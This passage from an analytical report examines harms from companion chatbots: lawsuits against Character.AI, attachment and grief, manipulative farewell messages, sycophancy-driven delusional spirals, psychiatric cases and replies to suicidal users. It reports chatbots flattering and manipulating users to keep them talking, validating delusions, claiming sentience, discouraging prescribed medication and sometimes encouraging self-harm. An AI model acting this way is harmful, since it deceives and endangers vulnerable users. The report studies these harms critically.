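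The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint*, filed in January 2026, alleges that Character.AI exposed minors to sexual conversations and role-play, violence and drug use, and that children could easily give a false age. The lawsuit also cites the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 13-year-old, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

The state released much of the detail only on 7 October 2026, when it filed an unredacted version. The newly public examples that Horwitz describes concern cruelty and self-harm rather than sex. One chatbot allegedly encouraged a user who was already thinking about self-harm. Another user told the company's help centre in March 2025 that a chatbot had become aggressive, dismissed them as a mentally ill child and told them to kill themselves.

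If that email is genuine, it is unusually useful evidence, because the user wrote it at the time and sent it to the company long before the state sued. The other examples are harder to assess, because nobody outside the case knows how the conversations came about. The filing alleges that at least some of the users were children, but doesn't give every user's age.

Character.AI didn't immediately comment on the unredacted filing, though it has said it prioritises users' safety. Google said it had played no part in developing the company's products. On 12 October, five days after the filing, Character.AI announced its bankruptcy. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) blames legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, and says the platform will stay open while the company looks for a suitable buyer but will close if it can't find one.

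The tests and the lawsuits seem to support each other, but they aren't fully independent. Kentucky's complaint cites Common Sense Media's assessment for its claim that chatbots made sexual advances and engaged in sexual role-play. That assessment had cited the Setzer and Texas cases as reasons for keeping minors off the platform, and described some of the allegations as if they were established facts. ParentsTogether Action based its fictional children partly on earlier reports of what had happened to real children. The agreement among these three documents may therefore come partly from a few original cases.

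### How often it happens and how children fare afterwards

Most surveys of teenagers ask whether they use chatbots and what for, so they provide little information about sexual or violent role-play. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 teenagers in April and May 2025, and about a third of those who used AI companions did so for social interaction and relationships, according to MediaPost's *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says*. That category includes both practising conversation and having a romance with a companion. Common Sense Media later found that 17% of young users had encountered something that "wasn't OK", which could refer to a sexual advance or a gruesome story.

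In 2025, Aura, which sells parental-control software, published an analysis of the online activity of roughly 3,000 children aged 5 to 17 whose parents used its product. Of the children who turned to AI for companionship, 37% had conversations involving violence, and about half of those conversations included sexual violence.

These numbers are alarming, and they have the advantage of coming from real children's activity instead of testers' accounts. But families who pay for monitoring software may differ from others, perhaps because the parents were already worried. Aura's definition of violence covers aggression and physical harm in general, so it could include a sword fight in a fantasy story. The figures also don't show whether the child or the chatbot introduced the violence, or whether it upset the child.

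No published study appears to have assessed minors who had sexual or abusive conversations with chatbots, then followed up months later to compare them with similar children who hadn't. Common Sense Media acknowledges that researchers haven't had enough time to understand the long-term risks. According to The Markup, it also criticises a study that companion companies cite as evidence of benefits, because participants had used Replika for only a month. The same criticism applies even more strongly to claims of lasting harm based on a 15-minute test by an adult.

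Without follow-up data, experts draw on research on abuse by people. Radesky notes that online sexual exploitation can leave children with intense shame or hypersexualised behaviour, and argues that adults should take grooming by AI no less seriously. The alleged effects on the younger Texas child fit that description. The harm may depend largely on whether the child believes a real person is behind the character, as it may for Replika's adult users. ParentsTogether Action's testers found that several characters insisted they were human.

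Children also differ in how they handle chatbots. Futurism's *Kid Vicious* mentions research suggesting that many young people are learning to set healthy boundaries with them, while others are not. A child who finds a sexual message ridiculous and shows it to a friend is in a different position from one who has kept a romance with a chatbot secret for months. The second child is harder to study, because surveys that require a parent's permission or the child's willingness to talk about the relationship are likely to miss them.

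Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 could have provided some of the missing evidence. Researchers could have measured the sleep, mood and friendships of heavy users before and after the ban, and compared them with those of teenagers who had never used the app. The results would still have been hard to interpret, because losing a companion can be distressing in itself and some of the teenagers would have moved to other apps.

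## Attachment, dependence and the loss of a companion

A companion chatbot can also harm someone without writing anything sexual or cruel. A user may get kind messages from it every evening for a year, come to rely on it more than on any person, and find it hard to stop. The company can then change or withdraw the chatbot overnight.

### How reliance builds up

Suppose a man comes home after a bad day and tells a companion chatbot that his colleagues think he is useless. It takes his side, as a sycophantic system usually will, and he feels better. Next time he opens the app sooner, because it helped before and his friends might be busy. As he confides more, the software has more notes about him to draw on, so its replies suit him better. After some months he sees less of his friends, who have stopped inviting him, so on the next bad day the chatbot is the easiest option.

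No study has followed people through this whole cycle, but there is evidence for parts of it. Companion chatbots do seem to relieve loneliness. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, describes experiments by his own team in which talking to one eased loneliness more than journaling or watching YouTube, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Over a week of daily use, the benefit recurred but did not build up, so a user who feels better for an evening and is just as lonely the next day has a good reason to come back.

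Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Those who used it most intensively at first were using it more for companionship and confiding in it more a year later, even after the researchers controlled for how much they had done so at the start. Someone who starts using a chatbot for entertainment might therefore later use it for company.

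The last step, in which the chatbot takes the place of people, matters most for harm and is the hardest to establish.

### Attachment and emotional dependence

Psychologists first developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. It gives four signs of attachment: a person wants to stay close to someone, suffers when they are apart, turns to them for comfort, and gets enough security from the bond to get on with the rest of life. De Freitas argues that users of companion chatbots show all four, though he considers the evidence for the fourth the weakest. In one survey he cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users placed ChatGPT below all their human relationships.

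Attachment to a chatbot is not harmful in itself, since people also get attached to pets, celebrities and old cars. Users are emotionally dependent when they rely on a chatbot for comfort or company, find it hard to cut back, and let it crowd out other support. A woman who chats to her companion before bed and misses it when the app is down is attached. She is dependent if she has tried several times to stop and now turns down invitations so that she can stay in with it.

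Questionnaires don't always separate attachment from dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by OpenAI and MIT that scored emotional dependence from 1 to 5, using questions about needing the chatbot and feeling distress when apart from it. Distress at separation is also a sign of ordinary attachment, so a moderate score could mean little more than fondness. The trial measured contact with other people separately, which helps distinguish the two.

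Users who form a close bond with a chatbot aren't necessarily lonely. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI socially, three-quarters of them with a general-purpose assistant. They sorted the users into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a useful object to those with an intimate bond. The closer the bond, the more users felt that their need for care and belonging was being met, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. The survey was taken only once, so it can't show whether the bond had changed anyone's loneliness, but it suggests that users can feel cared for by a chatbot without being less lonely.

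Some of the young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed said their AI romance felt like a drug they couldn't quit.

### What companion apps send when users say goodbye

Companion apps can also make it harder to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o pose as a user. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used at least one emotional tactic to keep the user talking. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used these tactics.

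The researchers then tested whether the tactics worked by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot named Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Jessie replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Further messages from the user (average) | Further time (average) |
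|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 13% | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

All five replies kept people in the conversation longer than the ordinary farewell did. The hint raised the number of messages by 1.31 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary), and the other tactics by between 0.43 and 0.67. Psychologists often call an effect of 0.8 or more large.

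Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the continued chats, and in about three-quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving. Many users were polite about it, even when the chatbot had just described grabbing their arm.

In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. In another, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to give up the app. The pleading and the arm-grabbing raised those ratings, but the hint did not. A company that tracked only complaints would therefore have the least reason to remove the most effective tactic.

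These experiments show that a single message can delay someone's exit, but not that it makes anyone dependent. The participants were paid strangers who said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and "What is it?" is a natural reply to someone who hints that they have one more thing to say. If a user got such a hint every night and it always had the same effect, she would spend about eight more hours a year chatting. Most users may rarely trigger it, since only 12% to 23% of the real conversations the researchers checked contained a goodbye.

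The paper also treats the replies as a business tactic, and the companies do profit when users stay. But the replies may have other causes. On several of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters, some of which users may have written to be clingy. A model that imitates human lovers would also produce some reluctant farewells even if nobody designed it to. Flourish's results suggest that a company can prevent such replies, whatever their cause.

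De Freitas, who led this research too, has since proposed that pleading chatbots exploit people's urge to look after others, so that users stay partly because leaving feels like abandoning someone in need. His experiment gives this little support, because pleading was the least effective of the five tactics and guilt explained none of the effects. But few people would feel responsible for a chatbot they had first used 15 minutes earlier. De Freitas predicts that pleading will work better on users who are already attached, which researchers could test fairly easily.

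### Four studies over time

Researchers have to follow people for weeks or months to find out whether companionship with a chatbot leaves them worse off. Fang's trial assigned people to use ChatGPT by text or in one of two voice styles, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or subjects of their choice. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned people to either Replika or word games such as Wordle. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, instead surveyed people in four Western countries about chatbot use they had chosen themselves, as *Living with AI Companions* did with Character.AI users.

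| Study | People | Length | Use | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | ChatGPT, at least 5 minutes a day | Loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence, problematic use | No significant difference between assigned versions; those who chose to chat longer did worse on all four |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183, of whom 155 finished | 21 days | Replika or word games, at least 10 minutes a day | Loneliness, social health | No significant difference |
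| Folk and Dunn | Over 2,000 | 12 months | Whatever people chose | Emotional isolation (one question), social connection (a broader scale) | More use predicted more isolation, but not less connection |
| *Living with AI Companions* | 1,182, of whom 439 returned | About 12 months | Whatever people chose, on Character.AI | Well-being, time with people in person | Sustained use went with less time with people and slightly lower well-being |

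The result for Fang's trial comes from the revised abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. The March 2025 abstract reported that voice chatbots left people less lonely and less dependent than text chatbots did, at least at low levels of use. The revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned chatbot versions, so claims that voice mode protects users rest on a superseded analysis. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made anyone lonelier.

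*Living with AI Companions* found that chatbot use had a very small negative effect on well-being through reduced contact with people. Users one standard deviation above average in chatbot use scored about 0.02 standard deviations lower on well-being through this effect. A difference of that size on an IQ test would be about a third of a point. Chatbot use at the start of the study did not directly predict well-being a year later.

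Even that small link may not mean that chatbots took the place of friends. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so some users may have lost touch with friends first and turned to Character.AI afterwards. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants had also dropped out, and the heaviest users were among the most likely to do so. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but this can't recover the answers those people would have given.

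### Why the results differ

The biggest difference is that Guingrich and Graziano's participants talked to Replika because they were paid to, while the heaviest users in the surveys wanted to talk to a chatbot for hours, perhaps because they were lonely. Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants not to disclose sensitive information, which was sensible for privacy but limited the confiding that starts the cycle of reliance.

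Fang's trial shows both patterns in the same 981 people. The versions that researchers assigned made no detectable difference, but people who chose to spend more time chatting had worse results on every measure. The trials and the surveys therefore seem to contradict each other less than they first appeared to. A short daily chat probably does little harm to most adults over a few weeks. Heavy voluntary use is a warning sign, but it may be as much a symptom of the trouble as a cause.

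The studies also cover different relationships. Fang's participants used a general-purpose assistant, and some discussed topics such as how historical events shaped technology. More than 70% had never tried a companion chatbot. The Character.AI users were more involved, but only about 4% of those still chatting after a year described a romantic or intimate partner. None of the four studies provides much evidence about people who consider themselves in love with a chatbot, who might be the most likely to become dependent.

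An average can also hide opposite effects on different users. If a chatbot raised the well-being of 80 people by one point each and lowered that of 20 others by four, the average change would be zero. Some evidence suggests that effects do differ between users. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being.

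Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who badly wanted company at the start were more likely to see Replika as humanlike. Those who did reported greater effects on their relationships with family and friends, which they mostly considered good, but their social health scores did not show these effects. People who attributed a mind to the word games also reported more social effects from playing them, so part of the link may reflect how some people fill in questionnaires.

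A chatbot may affect some feelings faster than others. Dunn explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that emotional isolation can change within months, whereas people's sense of their place among others is more stable. That difference could explain her mixed result, but so could chance, because the study measured isolation with a single question and the researchers were looking for patterns rather than testing a prediction they had fixed in advance. She and Folk therefore urge caution.

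### Benefits and the amplifier effect

Users often say a companion has helped them. Chen and Hiniker's interviewees described better moods, fewer symptoms of mental illness and practice at communicating. Some used the chatbot alongside professional treatment. De Freitas cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from killing themselves. He also cites a six-week study in which students assigned a wellness companion reported better well-being than students without one.

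A chatbot can also encourage people to talk to each other. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with AI were more likely to later have it with the person concerned.

The benefit looks smaller when the alternative is human company. Another of Dunn's experiments assigned university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to a randomly chosen student, or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and talking to the chatbot reduced it no more than writing in a journal. De Freitas objects that the student pairs had first met briefly in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. The journal is the fairer comparison for someone who is lonely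 at two in the morning, since they usually don't have a friendly student to talk to.

As Pang and colleagues suggest, a chatbot may amplify a user's emotional state because it follows the user's lead and puts up almost no resistance. A user who is gaining confidence gets encouragement and may try more things with other people, while one who is avoiding people becomes more comfortable doing so.

The theory fits what is known about sycophancy, but it is hard to prove wrong from interviews, because people who already know the outcome can always find an earlier state of mind that matches it. A better test would measure people's state of mind before they start using a chatbot and predict who will benefit and who will be harmed. Folk and Dunn's findings fit the half of the theory about users who are harmed, since on one measure isolation led to more chatbot use and more use led to further isolation.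 Support for the half about users who benefit still comes mostly from their own accounts.

### When a companion changes or disappears

Even a relationship that helps the user depends on a company's decisions. Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika without warning in February 2023. The companions kept their names and faces but no longer responded as lovers. Users on Reddit described grief like that of losing a human partner, and the forum's moderators pinned suicide hotlines.

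De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after the change. The later posts contained more sadness, signs of poor mental health and complaints that the companion's personality was gone. The researchers also asked Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. The users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, but less than a pet. The posts suggest that these predictions were roughly right, though people aren't always good at predicting their own grief.

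Users of a general-purpose assistant had a similar reaction in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed access to an older model, GPT-4o. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a wave of protest in which people wrote about GPT-4o as a lost friend or companion. De Freitas describes the reaction as milder than the one among Replika users, perhaps because fewer ChatGPT users were attached to the chatbot. In both groups, however, people who treated the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show distress.

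When the companion app Soulmate closed, a researcher collected responses from 58 of its users. Most described the closure as a serious loss, and often as a literal or metaphorical death. Many tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

Do and colleagues made the first broad comparison of such events. They identified 30 events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including shutdowns, new models, lost features and limits on chat. They had enough data on 19 of the events to analyse about seven million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used programs to classify the posts and comments for signs of distress, and used posts from unrelated forums to help account for wider trends.

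After an average event, the odds that a post contained suicidal language rose by an estimated 11.5%, with a plausible range from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%. If 20 in every 1,000 posts had contained suicidal language before the event, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 22. The odds rose by 10.1% for anxiety and 5.8% for stress, and the stress then faded gradually.

When a company removed something users relied on to keep their relationship with a chatbot going, the odds of suicidal language rose about 46% more than when a change left the relationship intact. Loneliness increased more when the company gave no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations or keep using the old model for a while.

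These changes were measured in forum posts and may overstate the change in people's health. A sudden loss prompts more upset users than contented ones to post on Reddit, so the share of distressed posts can rise even if nobody becomes ill. A program may also misclassify posts saying that a companion has died as expressing suicidal thoughts. The researchers included most changes to the companions only if there was a record of users reacting badly, which leaves out updates that nobody minded. The study is still good evidence that this kind of grief is not limited to Replika users.

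Companies made half of the 30 changes at least partly for safety or to comply with laws and other outside rules. These included Replika's removal of erotic role-play and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors. Making a chatbot less sexual or less flattering may therefore protect some users but take a companion away from others. That is a reason to plan the change, though not a good reason to leave a dangerous product alone. Companies gave adequate notice in only ten of the 30 cases and practical help in eight.

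Advance warning probably eases the loss of a companion somewhat. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people warned before an AI interaction ended felt less loss than those who weren't, especially if they were strongly attached. Their own data are less clear. Poor communication had no detectable effect on the immediate reaction and was followed only by a slower rise in depressed language. Character.AI's adult users have at least had some warning that their companions may disappear.

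## Delusions and suicidal crises in long conversations

People who confide in a chatbot for months may come to trust its judgement as well as enjoy its company. That trust can do serious harm when the user is wondering whether a strange idea is true or whether to go on living.

In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites his case, reported in The New York Times, as an example of a delusional spiral, a long conversation in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together.

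For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Many had started with practical or creative work, then moved on to emotional support, role-play or grand theories developed with the chatbot. Some came to believe that the chatbot was alive, and some publicised their theories or pursued patents. The harms included lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a research review, finds a similar progression in press reports.

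### How a false belief grows

Suppose a man thinks up a new theory of gravity and gives it a 1% chance of being right. He describes it to a chatbot, which calls it a remarkable insight. He takes the praise as evidence, so he adds to the theory and states it more boldly. The chatbot's praise is now part of the text that the model continues, which makes more praise likely. Sycophancy, the model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, has the same effect.

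Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how fast this can go. It multiplies the odds of the belief by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{praise} \mid \text{theory is right})}{P(\text{praise} \mid \text{theory is wrong})}$$

A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. If the man assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to praise a right theory as a wrong one, each reply that praises his theory doubles the odds he gives it of being right.

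| Flattering replies | Odds that the theory is right | His belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 2 to 99 | 2% |
| 3 | 8 to 99 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 to 99 | 24% |
| 7 | 128 to 99 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% |

After seven replies he thinks the theory is probably right. His arithmetic is correct, but he is wrong to treat the chatbot's flattery as evidence. A chatbot that praises every theory is as likely to praise a wrong one as a right one, so the true likelihood ratio is 1, and his belief should have stayed at 1% however many replies he got.

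A little scepticism helps less in a long conversation. If he discounts the praise heavily, using a ratio of 1.2, seven replies raise his confidence to only about 3.5%, but 26 replies raise it past 50%. Real people don't update their beliefs this neatly, and many would get bored of the praise or ask a physicist.

### Simulated users and a test with real ones

Chandra and colleagues simulated this sort of reasoning on a computer. A simulated user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion and the chatbot answers with one of two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it honestly. A sycophantic one picks, or invents, whatever best supports the opinion she just stated. She then updates her belief by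 Bayes' rule, assuming the chatbot is impartial.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that was sycophantic in every reply. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one reply out of ten misled significantly more users than the impartial one.

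The researchers also tested two remedies. Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduced the number of spirals but didn't eliminate them, because selected facts can still mislead. Telling users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. Warned users quickly learned to ignore an extremely sycophantic chatbot, but a moderately sycophantic one still misled some of them. Torres's spiral continued even after he came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him.

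The simulation is good evidence that someone can spiral without being stupid or ill, but poor evidence of how often this happens to real people. The simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot and starts out giving the false belief a 50% chance of being true, whereas hardly anyone starts out that unsure about whether the universe is fake. Simulated users who began with more confidence in the truth spiralled less often.

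Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, ran an experiment with 557 people. Each saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, while an AI supplied further examples. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two", and an AI that responds with 8-10-12 seems to confirm that guess. Only 5.9% of those who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences of even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as chatbots explicitly told to be sycophantic.

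Failing a five-minute number puzzle is very different from having a delusion. The choice of examples also probably misled people more than praise did. When the researchers told the chatbot to validate people enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule, which was no worse than with the ordinary version.

Models differ in how far they go along with a delusion. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues had a language model play a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudoscientific ideas, and research assistants graded ChatGPT's replies over 20 turns. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behaviour such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, but GPT-5 still flattered the user and rarely pushed back. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test based on real transcripts, found no steady improvement in safety from one model to the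 next.

### What 19 users' chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), the study of 19 harmed users that JCOTS describes, is the fullest record of real spirals. Most of the logs came from members of a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and some came from people whose stories the press had already covered. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest with 5,067 messages. Where the model was known, it was usually GPT-4o.

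The team wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a user expressing loneliness or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. They then used a language model to check every message against the codes.

| What the messages contained | Share |
|---|---|
| Some form of sycophancy | Over 70% of chatbot messages |
| Grand significance attributed to the user or the conversation | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
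| A claim or hint that the chatbot is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Delusional thinking by the user | 15.5% of user messages |
| Any sign of delusion, on either side | Over 45% of all messages |

About half the logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half included discussions of AI sentience. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. One had been writing a screenplay with it and fell in love with a recurring character. Another died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

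Romance and claims of sentience tended to go together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long, on average, after a romantic message from either side as after a message that wasn't romantic. Romantic messages may keep people talking, but the figure doesn't show this, because someone who is already absorbed in a chatbot is likely both to write such messages and to keep talking.

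Some of the rates are probably too high. When human raters checked a sample, most of them agreed with the program on 13 of the 14 messages it had labelled as claims of sentience, but on only four of the 13 it had labelled as attributing grand significance. The sycophancy figure also covers some fairly harmless behaviour, including one of its most common components, restating what the user has just said.

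Moore and colleagues also give conflicting figures for how often chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence after a user expressed violent thoughts. Their paper gives 17% in one place and 33.3% in another, where it also reports that chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. The team's summary of the published paper uses 33.3% and 16.7%, so the 17% is probably the rate of discouragement with the wrong label.

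The figures for romance also conflict. The paper reports romantic messages in all 19 logs, but the summary says that 15 of the 19 users expressed romantic interest. Fifteen is the number of users who sent at least five such messages, so the other four may have sent fewer. The researchers don't explain this discrepancy or the previous one, and the explanations given here for both are inferences.

### Who keeps the spiral going

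Several members of the same team used the logs to work out whether the user or the chatbot does more to sustain a delusion. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model in which each delusional message makes further ones more likely from both the user and the chatbot, and this effect fades with each turn.

A user's delusional message had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted nearly twice as long. The effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones took about two and a half turns to halve, so it could build up over a conversation. On average, those earlier messages roughly tripled the chatbot's odds of endorsing a delusion, while each of the other influences raised the odds by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5.

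The user tends to start the spiral, and the chatbot's consistency with what it has already written does the most to sustain it. This suggests that sycophancy, the usual explanation, is not the only cause. If this account is right, starting a fresh chat should interrupt a spiral, unless the software carries over notes from earlier chats. Some of the users worked against this by pasting text into new chats to bring back "their" chatbot.

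The method shows which messages tend to come before others, but not whether one caused another. A week without sleep could make a user's messages more delusional whatever the chatbot wrote. All 19 people had been through a severe episode, so the study can't compare their logs with those of people who discussed a strange idea with a chatbot and then dropped it.

### Psychiatric case reports

Case reports include a diagnosis and a medical history, which chat logs lack. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had never been psychotic before, though she had several risk factors, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Live Science reports that the chatbot mentioned "digital resurrection tools" and told her she wasn't crazy.

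Her delusions went away after a hospital stay and antipsychotic medication, but came back three months later. By then she had stopped the medication and restarted prescription stimulants, and she was still using chatbots intensively, so it is hard to say what caused the relapse. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who wasn't involved in the case, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause of her illness.

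In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) use a transcript to describe the case of a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who took magic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total and talked at length with ChatGPT. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected.

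ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it mostly agreed with him. When he asked whether he had "completed life", it answered that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it told him that mania usually involves a loss of insight. This should have worried him, but the chatbot complimented him by saying that he, in contrast, was checking in and wanted care. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed in the emergency department. He refused the drug and said the chatbot's advice had influenced him.

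The hospital detained him, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". He recovered over several weeks. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause and call any contribution by the chatbot speculative. The patient said the conversation had left him attached to the chatbot and that he had ignored his family, friends and doctors. He later put the same prompt to a different model and got a suggestion to see a doctor.

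Two other reports concern younger patients. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with delusions and hallucinations after exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot's replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and hadn't been sleeping, and doctors looked extensively for a physical cause. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that he was receiving coded messages. After six weeks, medication had helped him only a little, and by then he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

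These cases are better evidence that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion and interfere with treatment than that it can start one, because drugs, sleeplessness or an existing illness could explain the onset in most of them. A few published cases also cannot show how common the problem is. Psychiatric records and OpenAI's own estimates are more useful for that.

### Why the name is disputed

Many psychiatrists dislike the phrase "AI psychosis" because it seems to blame the AI when the cause is so uncertain, and because "psychosis" can cover hallucinations and disorganised thinking as well as delusions. Shah and Morrin's patient, like many of those described in the press, had delusions but no hallucinations.

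Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, argue that "AI psychosis" is most likely not a new condition, because people with psychosis have long worked the technology of their day into their delusions. They accept that chatbots differ from books and films in one important way, by replying to the user. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, use the phrase as a description but make no claim about cause. Pierre prefers "AI-associated psychosis".

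Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, use the term "AI-associated delusions", which seems the best of these names because it implies the least. They think chatbots may differ from earlier technology by helping to build the delusion. In their account, the chatbot mirrors the user's language, produces endless material tailored to them, and validates it without checking it against reality. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

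### When the user is suicidal

A suicidal user's belief that "nobody would miss me" can grow in the same way as a delusional theory of gravity. The user states the belief, the chatbot sympathises, and the sympathy sounds like agreement.

A chatbot can reasonably acknowledge a suicidal user's pain, as a counsellor would, and Moore and colleagues note that talking about suicidal thoughts can help. But it is dangerous for the chatbot to validate the user's conclusion along with the feeling, for example by agreeing that their exhaustion makes sense and that wanting to die does too. A chatbot trained to please can easily do this, especially if the user objects to being contradicted.

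A chatbot can also discourage someone from telling their family without forbidding it. In Moore's logs, 17 of the 19 users received at least five messages that the program labelled as claims to understand or support them in a way that other people didn't. Such messages can feel like affection to a lonely user, and if that user is suicidal, they can also be a reason not to ask their family for help.

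In role-play, a statement about suicide can also read as part of the story. Suppose a user has spent months in a love story with a character who lives in another world, and he types that he is coming to join her. In the story this means a journey, so the character will probably reply that she can't wait. If he means that he is going to kill himself, the chatbot has encouraged him, and a filter that looks for words about suicide may miss the message. The Setzer lawsuit alleges a similar ambiguity in the boy's last exchange with his Character.AI companion.

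Moore's team found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and estimated how often the chatbot gave various kinds of response within the next three messages.

| Chatbot's response | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Acknowledged the painful feelings | 66.2% |
| Discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help | 56.4% |
| Encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 9.9% |

The categories overlap because a chatbot can sympathise and give a helpline number in the same message. The last figure is about seven cases.

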